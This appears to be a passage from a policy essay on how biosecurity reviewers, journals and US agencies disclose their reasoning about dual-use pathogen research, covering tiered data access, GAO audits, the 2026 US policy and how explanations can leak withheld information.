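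Wittmann recalled that the companies repaired the first weakness within a week or two, and that the team wrote the paper within a month and expanded it within two. By his account, the team then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years working out what to publish and how. His figures are rough, since the whole project lasted about two years and Horvitz puts the confidential work on methods and repairs alone at ten months. But deciding what to disclose clearly took longer than the first repair.

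Nearly everything known about this review comes from people who took part in it and hope others will copy it. IBBIS, the custodian, also has ties to the project. One of its staff helped write the paper, and the project's leaders gave it an endowment to run the scheme. I would not call that improper, because somebody has to pay for a permanent service, but the committee's decisions would be easier to trust if it included someone with no link to the paper.

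### Did the second arrangement solve the first one's problems?

The questions Casadevall and colleagues asked in 2013 are a fair test of the 2025 arrangement because they were not written with it in mind.

| Question from 2013 | Answer in 2025 |
|---|---|
| How will scientists get the data? | They apply to IBBIS. |
| What is a responsible scientist? | Someone with a recognisable institution, or a good reason for lacking one, and a legitimate use for the data. |
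| Who can have access? | Anyone the expert committee approves, once they have signed an agreement. |
| How will the data survive? | An endowment pays for storage, and a trusted successor takes over if IBBIS closes. |
| Does the restriction expire? | IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides. Microsoft's accounts give no date or test. |
| Does sharing need an export licence? | Microsoft's accounts of the scheme do not discuss it. |

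The last two rows are the weak ones. A promise to declassify data when the risk subsides is vaguer than the toxin editorial's condition, which tied the restriction to the absence of an antitoxin. Export law already applied to the bird flu teams when they agreed to limit distribution. Foreign applicants will want to know whether it also covers IBBIS's data, which depends on what the data are and who receives them.

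Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, told the National Academies in 2016 that the journal had decided in 2012 not to redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. He thought selective sharing was impractical, as WHO experts had concluded about the bird flu papers. The 2025 arrangement addresses most of his practical concerns, but not his doubt that information sent to a university would stay confidential. A non-disclosure agreement gives IBBIS grounds to complain about a leak, but IBBIS cannot retrieve a file that someone has copied.

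Campbell also objected that redaction prevents proper peer review and further research, and that uncertainty about publishing might put young scientists off the field. Tiered access only partly solves the first problem. A scientist who wants to check the results can apply for access, but must first explain the request to a committee and then keep part of what they learn secret, which could limit what they can publish in reply.

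The 2025 scheme faced easier conditions than the earlier cases. The companies had already improved their screening, so nobody urgently needed the restricted files to protect the public. The sensitive material is data and software, which one organisation can store and send. For the bird flu papers, many laboratories in many countries wanted the details at once, and for the toxin, scientists needed bacteria as well as a sequence. The 2025 case shows that a journal can run tiered access when there is time to design it and money to maintain it, but the officials who gave up on the idea in 2012 may still have been right about their own case.

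Horvitz wrote that, to the team's knowledge, no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard before. He hopes others will use the scheme as a template, and Alexanian said that IBBIS was already discussing similar schemes with other researchers. Imperiale and Relman had earlier proposed a similar scheme in their paper for the National Academies, with scientific societies controlling the information. Crook and Pannu (2026) have since proposed five levels of control for biological data used to train AI models. In a working paper on its own framework for assessing disclosure, the research organisation RAND observes that many institutions still have no systematic way to make disclosure decisions. Diggans has called for a shared vocabulary so that reviewers can use the same categories even when they disagree.

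### What do journals' own records show?

Few journals have had to explain a restriction, because few have imposed one. The National Academies collected three surveys, all of which predate the toxin papers:

| Survey | Who took part | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 28 major life-science journals | Few English-language publishers, and no Russian or Chinese ones, had formal biosecurity policies. |
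| 2011 | 155 journals, a 39% response rate | 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use research; 5.8% had reviewed any in the previous five years. |
| 2012 | 127 chief editors in 27 countries | 11 had experience of biosecurity review; none reported ever refusing a paper on those grounds. |

The percentages for 2011 amount to about twelve journals with a policy and nine with any recent experience. In the 2012 survey, almost three-quarters of the editors agreed that they had a responsibility to consider biosecurity risks. Most had never had to act on that responsibility, and they had little consensus on how to do so.

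Campbell said that six papers at *Nature* from 2015 and 2016 had seemed to need a technical assessment of their risks, and that the journal rejected none of them on that basis. In the National Academies' account of his remarks, he did not say what the assessors had worried about or whether any authors changed their papers as a result. *Nature* could have described the general type of concern in each case, as an NSABB panel would, without identifying the papers.

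Some journals have described their procedures for handling worrying manuscripts. A casebook on managing biological risk by NTI (2023), a non-profit security organisation, includes case studies on the procedures of *Science* and the American Society for Microbiology, which publishes *mBio*. To learn how editors apply these procedures in practice, outsiders would need to know how many papers the editors flagged, how many they changed and what kinds of change they made.

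The small number of refusals may not be reassuring. Imperiale told the National Academies that neither editors nor peer reviewers are trained to identify hazardous research, and that it is unfair to expect journals to screen for it. He wanted funding agencies to identify risky projects at the start.

Both cases fit his view. Arnon's team told the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* about the danger of the toxin sequence, and Wittmann and Horvitz's team had been managing the hazard in its own work for more than a year before *Science* published anything, so neither journal had to discover the problem. A journal may never hold a review if authors do not notice a hazard or prefer not to mention it, and authors can post their work on a preprint server before any editor sees it.

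## What must government reviewers of pathogen research tell the public?

Since 2017, the US health department has reviewed proposed research that could make a pandemic pathogen more dangerous, which is the kind of early review Imperiale wanted. Reviewers at this stage can have an experiment changed or stopped, so they have more influence than the NSABB had over two finished bird flu papers, but they have had to explain much less. A policy the US government issued in July 2026 requires a new review body to disclose more, but the body could comply fully and still publish almost none of its reasoning.

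### The 2017 panel

In 2014 the government stopped funding experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. The NSABB advised in 2016 that a small part of this research needed an extra review before anyone funded it, and the health department introduced one in 2017.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its report *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes how the review worked. The review covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen would probably spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. It counts as enhanced if someone has increased its ability to spread or cause disease. Viruses found in nature do not count as enhanced, however dangerous they are.

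If an agency such as NIH "reasonably anticipated" that a project would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, it had to refer the proposal to a panel in the health department. The panel assessed the risks, the benefits and the laboratory's ability to work safely, then made a recommendation. The agency could reject the recommendation, and it reported its decision to the panel and the White House science office.

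The panel's eight criteria were public. They included whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the researchers were likely to communicate their results responsibly. If an agency decided to fund a project, the department published a description of it.

The department did not publish the panel's membership or deliberations. In 2018 the panel reviewed two bird flu projects that the 2014 pause had interrupted, and both resumed. Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, and Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, objected publicly in 2019 that outsiders could not see who had approved such work or why. In January 2020 the department asked the NSABB how to balance security against transparency for this research. In 2022 it widened the request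 to a review of the policies, and the board's 2023 report recommended more openness about these reviews.

The department listed the disciplines that the panel should include, such as biosafety, law and ethics, but did not disclose the members' qualifications. GAO said this made it harder for its auditors to judge whether the panel had enough expertise. The public had the same difficulty. By contrast, NIH publishes how it selects its ordinary grant reviewers and what rules they follow.

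The panel's chair told GAO's auditors that confidentiality protected the members' privacy and the integrity of the review. Officials added that staff had faced threats to their safety because people believed they were involved in this kind of research. Such threats are a serious reason to withhold names, but a much weaker reason to withhold fields of expertise. The chair did tell GAO that the members were health department officials with relevant expertise, including people from the programme that regulates dangerous pathogens.

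The department's reasons for not explaining how it applied the criteria have a similar weakness. Officials said they did not want to compromise researchers' intellectual property, and NIH said that confidentiality let reviewers criticise proposals frankly. Both concerns are about individual proposals, so they don't apply to a general explanation. For example, the department could have published in 2017 what officials told GAO: the panel judged whether an institution could work safely by looking at its record of following biosafety and security rules.

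Outsiders also could not tell whether the panel saw every project it should have. One expert told GAO that "reasonably anticipated," a phrase in the referral criteria, could mean either more likely than not or certain. Health department officials accepted that the phrase was open to interpretation. NIH officials thought the criteria were clear enough, although the NIH institute that funds most of this research had written its own guidance on when to refer a proposal. By September 2022, every referral had come from that institute. Even a full account of the panel's cases would leave out the projects that agencies had decided not to refer.

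GAO recommended that the department share non-sensitive information about the panel's composition and its use of the criteria. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, and it had not acted on the recommendation by December 2025.

### What the 2026 audit found

GAO later audited the health department's reviews of pathogen research more broadly. Its report, *High Risk Research* (20 January 2026), compares what the department's agencies told the public with what they told other parts of the government.

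By July 2025, according to the department's website, NIH had referred four projects to the panel. Researchers modified three or removed parts to make them acceptable for funding, and the fourth was not funded. For two of the projects, the panel recommended changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. It also concluded that no safer method could feasibly answer the same questions.

These summaries give outcomes but very few reasons. GAO's earlier audit describes an influenza proposal that the panel found acceptable with extra safeguards, but that NIH funded only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens. Either NIH was more cautious than the panel, or the researchers preferred to avoid the extra conditions. Someone who read only that three projects had been modified would not know that the funded project differed from the one the panel had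 found acceptable.

The agencies gave other information only to federal officials. In December 2024 they sent the president's homeland security adviser a report on projects involving DURC, including the results of their risk reviews and the measures in place to reduce the risks. NIH told the auditors that it supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving pathogens and toxins covered by the DURC policies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it had never refused a pathogen project because of its risks. GAO published these figures in a public report, and they seem unlikely to help anyone misuse the research.

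Officials disagreed about whether to publish more. FDA officials said they did not share the information because nobody required them to. Officials at NIH and at the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which coordinated the 2017 panel, said their websites already had some information about their procedures. But ASPR officials, like those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), also supported publishing more general information about risk reviews, such as how many projects were reviewed and how many were refused because of risk. The CDC officials added that agencies should first consider security and any private or proprietary information. The ASPR officials' view deserves particular weight because they knew what the panel's files contained.

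GAO recommended that the department publish the outcomes of risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk, and the total number of higher-risk projects, and keep this information up to date. The department again neither agreed nor disagreed. It said it had suspended all "dangerous gain-of-function research" under a presidential order and would ensure transparency about the research and its safeguards once a new policy was in place.

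The 2026 recommendation would help, but it calls for less disclosure of reviewers' reasoning than the 2023 one, which covered how reviewers apply their criteria. Totals alone don't show whether the FDA refused no proposals because they were safe or because its managers were lenient. The NSABB's six manuscripts left the same doubt. GAO could not resolve it either, because it examined whether the agencies had suitable procedures, not whether they followed them.

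### Local committees already publish minutes

A much larger group of reviewers sits on institutional biosafety committees, which check that laboratories can work safely with modified genetic material. NIH requires institutions that receive its money for this research to have such a committee and to post the minutes of every meeting held since 1 June 2025. University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), a notice to the university's researchers, explains that institutions may make allowable redactions first and that NIH publishes the names of all committee members.

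Under the rule, minutes from one of NIH's own committees list by name and role the ten members present at a meeting on 1 April, including two from outside the institution (NIH, 2026). Anyone can check whether a virologist attended, which GAO's auditors could not find out about the national panel.

In August 2026 NIH proposed to go further. Under the draft policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026), institutions would keep minutes and incident reports online for at least five years. Committees would need at least two members from outside the institution, and NIH would encourage them to open their meetings to the public. The draft is open for comment until 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

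Under a draft template from NIH (2026), committee minutes would record the main points of discussion, the reasons for each decision, the votes for and against, and any conditions. They would not have to attribute remarks to individuals, which answers much of the worry that minutes would discourage frank discussion. Committees could redact trade secrets, members' home addresses, and specific information that would directly compromise institutional or national security. They could not redact the names of members or lead researchers, or the name of a pathogen that the researchers' publications already mention.

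NIH also says that institutions should write down their criteria for redaction, and that most should be able to record a biosafety review without including sensitive information. A committee could therefore avoid many redactions by writing its minutes with publication in mind. However, the template does not call for explanations of individual redactions, so a reader may know the general criteria without knowing which one applied to a missing paragraph.

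These minutes are a better model for the form of a disclosure than for its content. Biosafety committees mostly consider accidents, deciding how to contain an organism, what training staff need and how to dispose of waste. They can do this well without asking whether the published results would help an attacker. Minutes that follow the template also include a good deal of scientific detail, including the organism's notable characteristics and the planned changes to it. That detail is harmless for the ordinary laboratory viruses in the template's worked examples. For a project that raised serious concerns about misuse, the scientific summary would need much heavier redaction than the votes, conditions and general reasons.

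### The July 2026 policy

The government's 2024 policy was due to replace the 2017 framework in May 2025. On 5 May, the White House ordered its science office to revise or replace the new policy within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older rules still applied in the meantime. The replacement arrived on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The US government's ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research allows some "potential" cases to go ahead after review. The researcher and a review committee at the researcher's institution write a full assessment of the risks and benefits and a plan to keep the project from becoming the banned kind. The funding agency sends both to a government-wide "independent third-party review body". The body decides whether the project falls outside the ban and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.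 The funding agency makes the final decision.

The funding agencies set up the body, and it will include officials as well as outside experts, so "third-party" overstates its independence. But members must have no conflicts of interest, and the body must provide their names, though the policy does not say to whom. The US government's summary calls the body "public-facing", which suggests that the names will be public. If so, the government has reversed its position on the secrecy of the 2017 panel, even though the threats that officials described may not have stopped.

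The body must also report publicly every year on its recommendations. In doing so it must avoid releasing five kinds of information:

- information that might compromise national security;
- information that might compromise the safety and security of research activities;
- confidential business information;
- sensitive information about identifiable people;
- information that might compromise legitimate intellectual property interests.

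Each exclusion is reasonable, but together they could justify leaving out nearly everything about a project. "Might compromise" is a low standard, and a cautious official could apply the second item to any description of an experiment or its safeguards. The third and fifth items protect commercial interests and have little to do with misuse. The policy does not require the body to label its omissions, and without labels readers cannot tell whether an omission protects the public or a company's product.

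Other records will stay inside the government. Funding agencies must report each year on the reviewed research to the White House science office, the national security adviser and the budget office. Institutions must tell their main funding agency about risky research they conduct with private money, and the government will treat those reports as proprietary where appropriate. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers say their work does not fall under the policy. The audit results would help show whether scientists recognise hazards in their own work, but the policy does not require anyone to publish them.

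Journals may learn more than the public. Authors must describe the precautions they took, any limits their funder imposed on sharing information, and the status of their institution's review, but only if a journal asks them to identify such research in their cover letters. The surveys of journals from 2009 to 2012 suggest that few had a policy that would lead them to ask. The US government encourages journals to consider special procedures but does not require them. Authors also do not have to pass on the national body's recommendation or its reasons, which an editor would probably find more useful than confirmation that a university committee had reviewed the project.

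### Which parts of a review stay unpublished

The table compares what the 2017 panel disclosed with what the local committees and the new national body would have to disclose. The last column covers only what the policy requires, and the national body could choose to publish more.

| Part of the review | 2017 panel | Local biosafety committee, under the draft template | New national body, under the 2026 policy |
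|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | The disciplines that the panel should include | Names, roles and expertise | Names, with confirmation that members have no conflicts of interest |
| Criteria | Eight criteria, with no account of how the panel applied them | The biosafety rules and the committee's rationale | The policy's definitions; no duty to publish the body's own criteria |
| Options considered | For two projects, a finding that no safer method was feasible | The main points of discussion | Nothing |
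| Judgement and dissent | The outcome | The vote count and the reasons | The recommendation; no duty to give reasons, votes or dissent |
| Conditions | A general account of some changes | Listed for each project | Nothing |
| Evidence | A description of each funded project | A summary of the project and its risks, with redactions | Nothing |

The new body is most open about its reviewers, the category in which the 2017 panel was least open. It could meet the policy's requirement on judgements by publishing only a list of projects marked "recommended" or "not recommended". The NSABB's bird flu report of April 2012 gave the public far more, including the votes and the arguments from both sides.

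The body still has to write its charter, procedures and criteria, so it can fill these gaps itself. Publishing the criteria would be the easiest improvement. The body will write them before it receives any projects, so they cannot reveal anything about a particular project.

### What has happened since July

None of the policy's main deadlines had passed by 7 October 2026. Counting from 20 July, agencies have until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for a federation of scientific societies, counts from the policy's public release on 28 July, which would make each deadline eight days later. The policy also gives two different deadlines for the guidance, 180 days in its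 opening section and 120 days in a later one.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a 28 July notice to researchers, says that projects flagged as potentially dangerous remain paused and can proceed only once the agencies have published their guidance and the review mechanisms exist. Scientists with suspended projects therefore have a strong reason to want the review body to start work quickly, and they may care less about how much it publishes.

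### Objections and the government's case

Most of the early criticism concerned the ban. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quoted the American Society for Microbiology as saying that the policy defines several kinds of research broadly, and that stopping them would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, thought the policy was a step towards holding other countries to American standards. Within the United States, he would rather the government invest in safe facilities and training than risk prohibiting useful work. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported similar fears about preparedness.

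Another complaint is more relevant to what reviewers should publish. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news digest for environmental journalists, reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear the rules' vague wording will confuse people about which studies the government will support.

The wording leaves the most important boundary unclear. The ban covers research that could do significant damage to society and has "a substantial risk" of producing one of seven listed outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily. Research that "could potentially" produce one of those outcomes goes to the review body instead. Scientists will disagree about when a potential outcome becomes a substantial risk. Under the policy, reviewers should also weigh the possible contribution to medicines and vaccines against the possible damage, so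 one project might be banned while another with the same risk goes to review.

The body will settle what these phrases mean in practice through its recommendations. If it publishes its reasons, researchers planning similar projects can see how it drew the line and design their experiments accordingly. Applicants will have to guess if it publishes only outcomes, so some will avoid legitimate research and others will submit proposals that have no chance. The same uncertainty affected referrals to the 2017 panel, and the government could have learned from GAO's criticism of it.

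The US government says the policy makes the rules clearer by replacing several complex and subjective policies with a single standard. It also says the policy makes everyone involved accountable, will restore public trust through a rigorous and impartial review, and is not intended to impede researchers' ability to conduct or publish basic or applied research. One body for the whole government should be more consistent than separate departmental panels, and a named membership and a yearly report give the public more information than it had before. But people cannot judge whether a review is rigorous from its conclusions, so the claim about trust depends on disclosures that the policy leaves optional.

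### Germany's anonymised cases and the WHO's guidance

The WHO's *Global Guidance Framework for the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences* (2022) includes transparency among its principles, but it is voluntary and leaves each country to decide what its reviewers should disclose.

The German Research Foundation and the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, run a Joint Committee on security-relevant research, a category that resembles DURC but extends beyond biology. Ethics committees at universities and research institutes review individual projects, and the Joint Committee reports on cases in anonymised form. Readers can learn what kind of problem came up and how a committee handled it, but not whose project it was.

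Anonymity would protect less in the United States. The 2017 panel received only four projects in about seven years, all from NIH, and public databases list NIH grants. A specialist could probably match an anonymised summary to a funded project within minutes. That may not matter much, because the department already published descriptions of the projects it funded. The summary would only need to leave out details that the public description omits.

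Anonymised reporting would be most useful for projects the body turns down. The public learns least about these, and because no grant follows, there is no public grant record that readers could match to the entry to identify the project. An invented entry in the body's annual report might read: "A university proposed to alter an animal virus to study why a vaccine sometimes fails. We recommended against funding by nine votes to three, because a safer method could answer most of the question. The minority thought the safer method would take too long to help with vaccine design. The applicants may submit a revised proposal." The entry gives the main alternative, the vote, the dissent and the next step without saying which virus the university wanted to alter or how.

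## How can an explanation give away what was withheld?

The invented entry for the US review body's annual report doesn't name the virus or give instructions, but its mention of an animal virus and a vaccine that sometimes fails might still help someone looking for a way to cause harm.

### Five kinds of leak

The simplest way an explanation can leak information is by drawing attention to an idea. If it mentions vaccine failure in animal viruses, a potential misuser who had never thought about the subject learns that experts worry about it. Hiding something can have the same effect. Bostrom warned that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A visible redaction therefore reveals something even without an explanation. Bostrom also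 thought that vivid descriptions can evoke states of mind that dry prose would not, which is a good reason to keep these explanations dry.

An explanation can also narrow a search. Someone who already intends harm doesn't need the idea, but may have too many options to try. If the explanation mentions an "animal virus", they can rule out some of those options, and if it mentions a "vaccine", they can rule out viruses that have none. Reassurance can also narrow the search, because if reviewers publicly clear most of a well-known list of experiments, readers can concentrate on the rest.

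Readers can sometimes fill a gap from the text around it. If a paper lists ten standard treatments in alphabetical order and the editor blacks out one row, anyone who knows the ten can name the missing one. A section heading, a reference list or the length of the gap can be just as revealing. Participants at the WHO's 2012 meeting made a similar objection to redacting the bird flu papers. An editor can rewrite the passage to hide the gap, but should then say elsewhere that material is missing, or readers will think they have the full account.

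Several harmless statements can reveal withheld information when combined. For example, a funder might name the laboratory, a journal the field, and a panel its concern in general terms. Each checks its own statement and finds nothing wrong, because the leak appears only when someone reads all three.

Finally, an explanation can confirm that something works, as the first atomic bomb did. A misuser may have had the right idea for years but never thought it worth the money. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how much language models help people with limited training in bioscience, acknowledges that its results create an attention hazard by showing that such people can perform at or above expert level with a model's help. The researchers published anyway because they thought concealment would obscure a fast-changing risk and hold back the development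 of safeguards.

### A search through forty candidates

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much two explanations of the same decision can differ. A misuser has 40 candidate methods, exactly one of which works. He thinks each is equally likely to work, tries them in random order without repeating any, and can tell when one works. The working method is equally likely to be in any position, so the expected number of tries is (40 + 1) / 2 = 20.5.

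Now suppose a panel announces that it is concerned only about one type of method, which covers four of the 40. The expected number of tries falls to (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5, so the panel has saved him 18 tries without publishing any technical instructions. If it had instead named its reviewers, its criteria and the conditions it imposed, and these would have been the same for any of the 40 methods, he would still expect to need 20.5 tries.

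| What the misuser learns | Expected tries |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.5 |
| The reviewers, criteria and conditions | 20.5 |
| Which of two equal halves of the list contains the method | 10.5 |
| Three separate facts, each of which halves the list | 3 |
| That the method is one of four | 2.5 |
| That the method is one of four, from a panel that is wrong a quarter of the time | 7.5 |

The fourth row is the danger of combining statements. Each fact alone would leave 20 candidates, but together they leave five.

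The last row covers the possibility that reviewers are wrong, as the botulinum toxin case showed they can be. A misuser who follows a bad lead wastes four tries before starting on the other 36, which raises the expected number of tries only from 20.5 to 22.5. Even a doubtful hint is therefore worth following.

The other assumptions matter more. Real misusers don't think every option is equally likely. According to *Reducing Guesswork via an Unreliable Oracle* (2017), a paper in information theory, a guesser who uses the best order needs at most (N + 1) / 2 guesses on average for N candidates, and needs that many only when all of them are equally likely. So 20.5 is the most tries a sensible misuser would expect to need without the panel's statement. If he already thought there was a 50% chance that the right method was among the panel's four, he would try those first and expect to need 12.5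 tries. The panel's statement would then save him ten tries instead of 18. Experts gain less from a hint than beginners do, provided the beginners can act on it.

Many people could not carry out the right method even if they knew which one it was. Lewis and colleagues thought that tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, may be an important barrier to misuse. The panel's statement saves no work for someone who can't carry out any of the 40 methods.

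For a capable but impatient person, the average understates the danger. If each try takes months and he will give up after five, a reliable hint raises his chance of success from one in eight to certainty. The calculation also leaves out anyone who starts searching because of the announcement.

The second statement is harmless only if its details are the same for all 40 candidates. If five of the seven reviewers study one family of viruses, their names narrow the search. A condition can also narrow it, such as the panel's promise to look again when a particular vaccine becomes available.

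A panel can limit what it gives away by choosing from a few standard phrases. *Distributed Storage for Data Security* (2014) contains an information-theoretic proof that extra information with only k possible values can reduce the expected number of guesses by at most a factor of k. A panel that must choose between two phrases can therefore at most halve the misuser's work, on average. Free prose has no such limit, because the panel could have written almost anything. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a four-level ladder of disclosure for that field. If readers learned only which level a project had received, the search through 40 candidates could fall to an average of 5.5 tries at worst. The limit applies to everything a panel reveals, so a standard phrase gives little protection if the panel then adds three paragraphs of its own. If the panel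 comments only on dangerous cases, silence also counts as one of the values.

### What to do with each part of a review

Most of a review survives these tests, although some parts need rewording first.

| Part of the review | Usually safe to publish | What may need rewording | What may need delay or a restricted audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Names and fields of a standing panel | The specialists called in for one case: give broad fields | Names, if staff face threats |
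| Criteria | The full list, before any case arrives | Which criterion decided the case, if it reveals a missing defence | Rarely anything |
| Options considered | The standard list, from full release to refusal | Options specific to the case, such as waiting for a named treatment | An option that would reveal an unrepaired weakness |
| Judgement and dissent | The outcome, the vote and the general reasons on each side | Claims about what makes the work dangerous | The detailed argument that the harm is feasible |
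| Conditions | Review dates, access rules and who enforces them | Conditions that name a step, material or organism | Conditions tied to a repair that is not finished |
| Evidence | The kinds of material that reviewers saw, and facts about defences that are already public | Summaries of test results | The underlying work and the misuse analysis |

The reviewers' judgement is the hardest part of a review to publish, because fuller reasons reveal more of the evidence. Reviewers can follow the NSABB, which described only what the information withheld from Fouchier's bird flu paper would make possible. Even that confirms that the danger exists, so this approach suits dangers readers already know about better than ones they have never considered.

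Delaying the explanation works when the danger is temporary, such as a flaw that companies will repair. It does little for a permanent weakness, where the realistic options are to word the explanation generally or share it only with vetted readers. In either case, someone should read the draft alongside everything already public. A vetted specialist who has not seen the withheld material could try to guess it from the draft. If the guess is close, the panel needs to revise the draft again.

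### The case for saying more

Reviewers who applied these precautions to every sentence would publish almost nothing. Lewis and colleagues would ask which form of disclosure gives defenders the greatest advantage over plausible attackers, instead of framing the problem as openness against secrecy. The answer depends on who the attackers are. If they are few and sophisticated, they probably already know the easily discovered hazards, so sharing those widely helps defenders and gives attackers little. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, even an obvious hazard may be one that most of them would never have found alone.

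An explanation that names the type of experiment would warn careless scientists, but it would also inform attackers, because nobody can control who reads it. The same problem arose in 2001, when Australian researchers working on a way to control mouse populations published a paper on a modified mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. The Australian government favoured publication largely because another team might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Others thought the paper only created a new risk for society, since mousepox is related to smallpox.

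Lewis and colleagues were also wary of imposing secrecy too late. A public dispute over whether a paper should have been published draws attention to the paper, shows attackers which approaches experts fear, and gives notoriety to scientists who want it. This is a reason to settle the wording before publication, when reviewers can still explain a decision calmly.

Several of the biosecurity specialists 80,000 Hours interviewed thought their field keeps too much to itself. One found it surprisingly hard even to define the problem, because colleagues would not describe it. Another thought that exciting stories about garage-built superweapons inspire dangerous people far more than the truth does, and that an honest account of the cost, delays and likelihood of being caught would put them off. The same expert complained that the government does not give the defenders who check DNA orders every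 sequence it believes may be dangerous.

A third expert argued that anyone able to exploit an advance in biotechnology can already read the literature, while people without the skill would struggle to use a new idea. This is the best reply to the forty-candidate example, because if it is right, the hint reaches only people who don't need it or can't use it. The *Novice Uplift* results weaken the claim about unskilled people, at least for work done on a computer. The claim about skilled people assumes that they have already noticed everything worth noticing, and Bostrom's point about the vast search gives some reason to doubt that.

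### Free speech as a check on reviewers

Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, accept that governments may sometimes censor research that could lead to a catastrophe, but they worry about how officials would decide. Regulators who simply weigh expected harm against expected benefit will tend to overestimate the harm and underestimate the benefit, because they will be blamed if research they allowed leads to an attack but not thanked if it leads to a cure decades later. Scientists who can't predict what regulators will decide will avoid harmless projects as well as dangerous ones.

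Evans and colleagues take two remedies from free-speech law and theory. The first is the separation of powers, so that the people who judge the danger don't answer to an agency with a stake in the decision. Evans and colleagues criticise the NSABB on this ground, because NIH coordinated the board, helped to shape its membership and funded the kind of research it advised on. The second remedy is a stricter test for more intrusive restrictions. American courts strike down a law that restricts speech because of its content unless the law serves a compelling interest, is narrowly tailored to that interest, and is the least restrictive means available.

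Evans and colleagues also draw on an early argument by the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who later modified his view. Scanlon thought reasonable people could accept a ban on bomb-making instructions, since they could still judge political questions for themselves. He thought they could not accept a ban on radical political argument, even if it prevented as much violence. Evans and colleagues place instructions for making a pandemic pathogen in the first group. By the same reasoning, a government would not be justified in suppressing climate research for being politically inconvenient.

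Although they wrote about censoring research, their test also works on the explanation of a review. Reviewers would have to justify each omission separately and show that rewording would not be enough. Scanlon's distinction also supports publishing most of the reasoning, because citizens need a panel's votes, criteria and arguments to judge how officials use their power. The distinction is less helpful for attention hazards. The sentence "this kind of experiment is dangerous" is not an instruction, and citizens should be able to debate such claims, but it may still help someone who wants to misuse the research.

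Evans and colleagues concede that it may be nearly impossible to stop a determined scientist from posting work online, but argue that even partial containment can be worthwhile if the possible harm is a global catastrophe. The argument is sound for the gravest cases, though officials could stretch it to cover many others, since almost any pathogen research could conceivably lead to disaster. The strict test is supposed to prevent that, and it only works if someone independent applies it.

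### Can reviewers score the hazard?

A scoring system might make these judgements less arbitrary. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) designed one for RAND's biosecurity centre and describe it in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. A research team answers ten questions when it submits its proposal and 16 more once the project is under way, then answers both sets again before publication. The questions cover benefits as well as risks.

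The scoring has five steps:

1. The team scores several questions about likelihood from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain), and several about consequences from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).
2. It averages each set of scores.
3. It converts the two averages into "anchored" scores that fit the grid.
4. It finds the matching box in a five-by-five grid, which puts the project in a low, intermediate, high or critical risk group.
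5. It reads off the recommended action for that group.

A project with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 falls in the intermediate group, so the team would publish its results without the method or sensitive data. If the project were in the high group, the team would share results only with selected people who need them, and if it were in the critical group, the team would not do the research. The centre's leaders make the final decision and can ask a panel of experts for advice.

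The system makes people answer the same questions in the same order, and a disagreement over whether a score should be 2 or 4 is easier to discuss than a general sense of unease. But the likelihoods are judgements, and the scientists who want to publish make them first. Atanda and colleagues tell teams to answer the questions on preventing and detecting misuse as best they can, and accept "I don't know" as an answer. They tried the questions in a tabletop exercise and on RAND's own projects, but don't report whether two teams would give the same project the same score.

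Likelihood scores are most troublesome for small probabilities. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that the lowest score can cover both a 1% chance and a 0.01% chance. If the misuse would kill a million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths in the first case and 100 in the second, yet both projects get the same score. They recommend extra care and direct calculation for unlikely catastrophes, but the calculation still needs a probability, and the record of past attacks is too short to supply one.

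An institution could safely publish the blank form and the grid, but publishing a project's exact box is riskier. The grid has 25 boxes, so the exact one reveals more than a broad rating would, and a high score for consequences can draw the attention of people looking for dangerous research. Atanda and colleagues suggest that institutions consider releasing case summaries that don't identify the project, or totals across many reviews.

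### Has an explanation ever helped a misuser?

None of these works identifies a case in which a published explanation of a security review led someone to misuse research. The nearest examples concern warnings. Lewis and colleagues report that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that the weapons must be useful and began its own programme, and that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start one. These cases are evidence that attention hazards are real, but they involve broad statements about a whole class of weapon, and a panel's account of one paper is much narrower.

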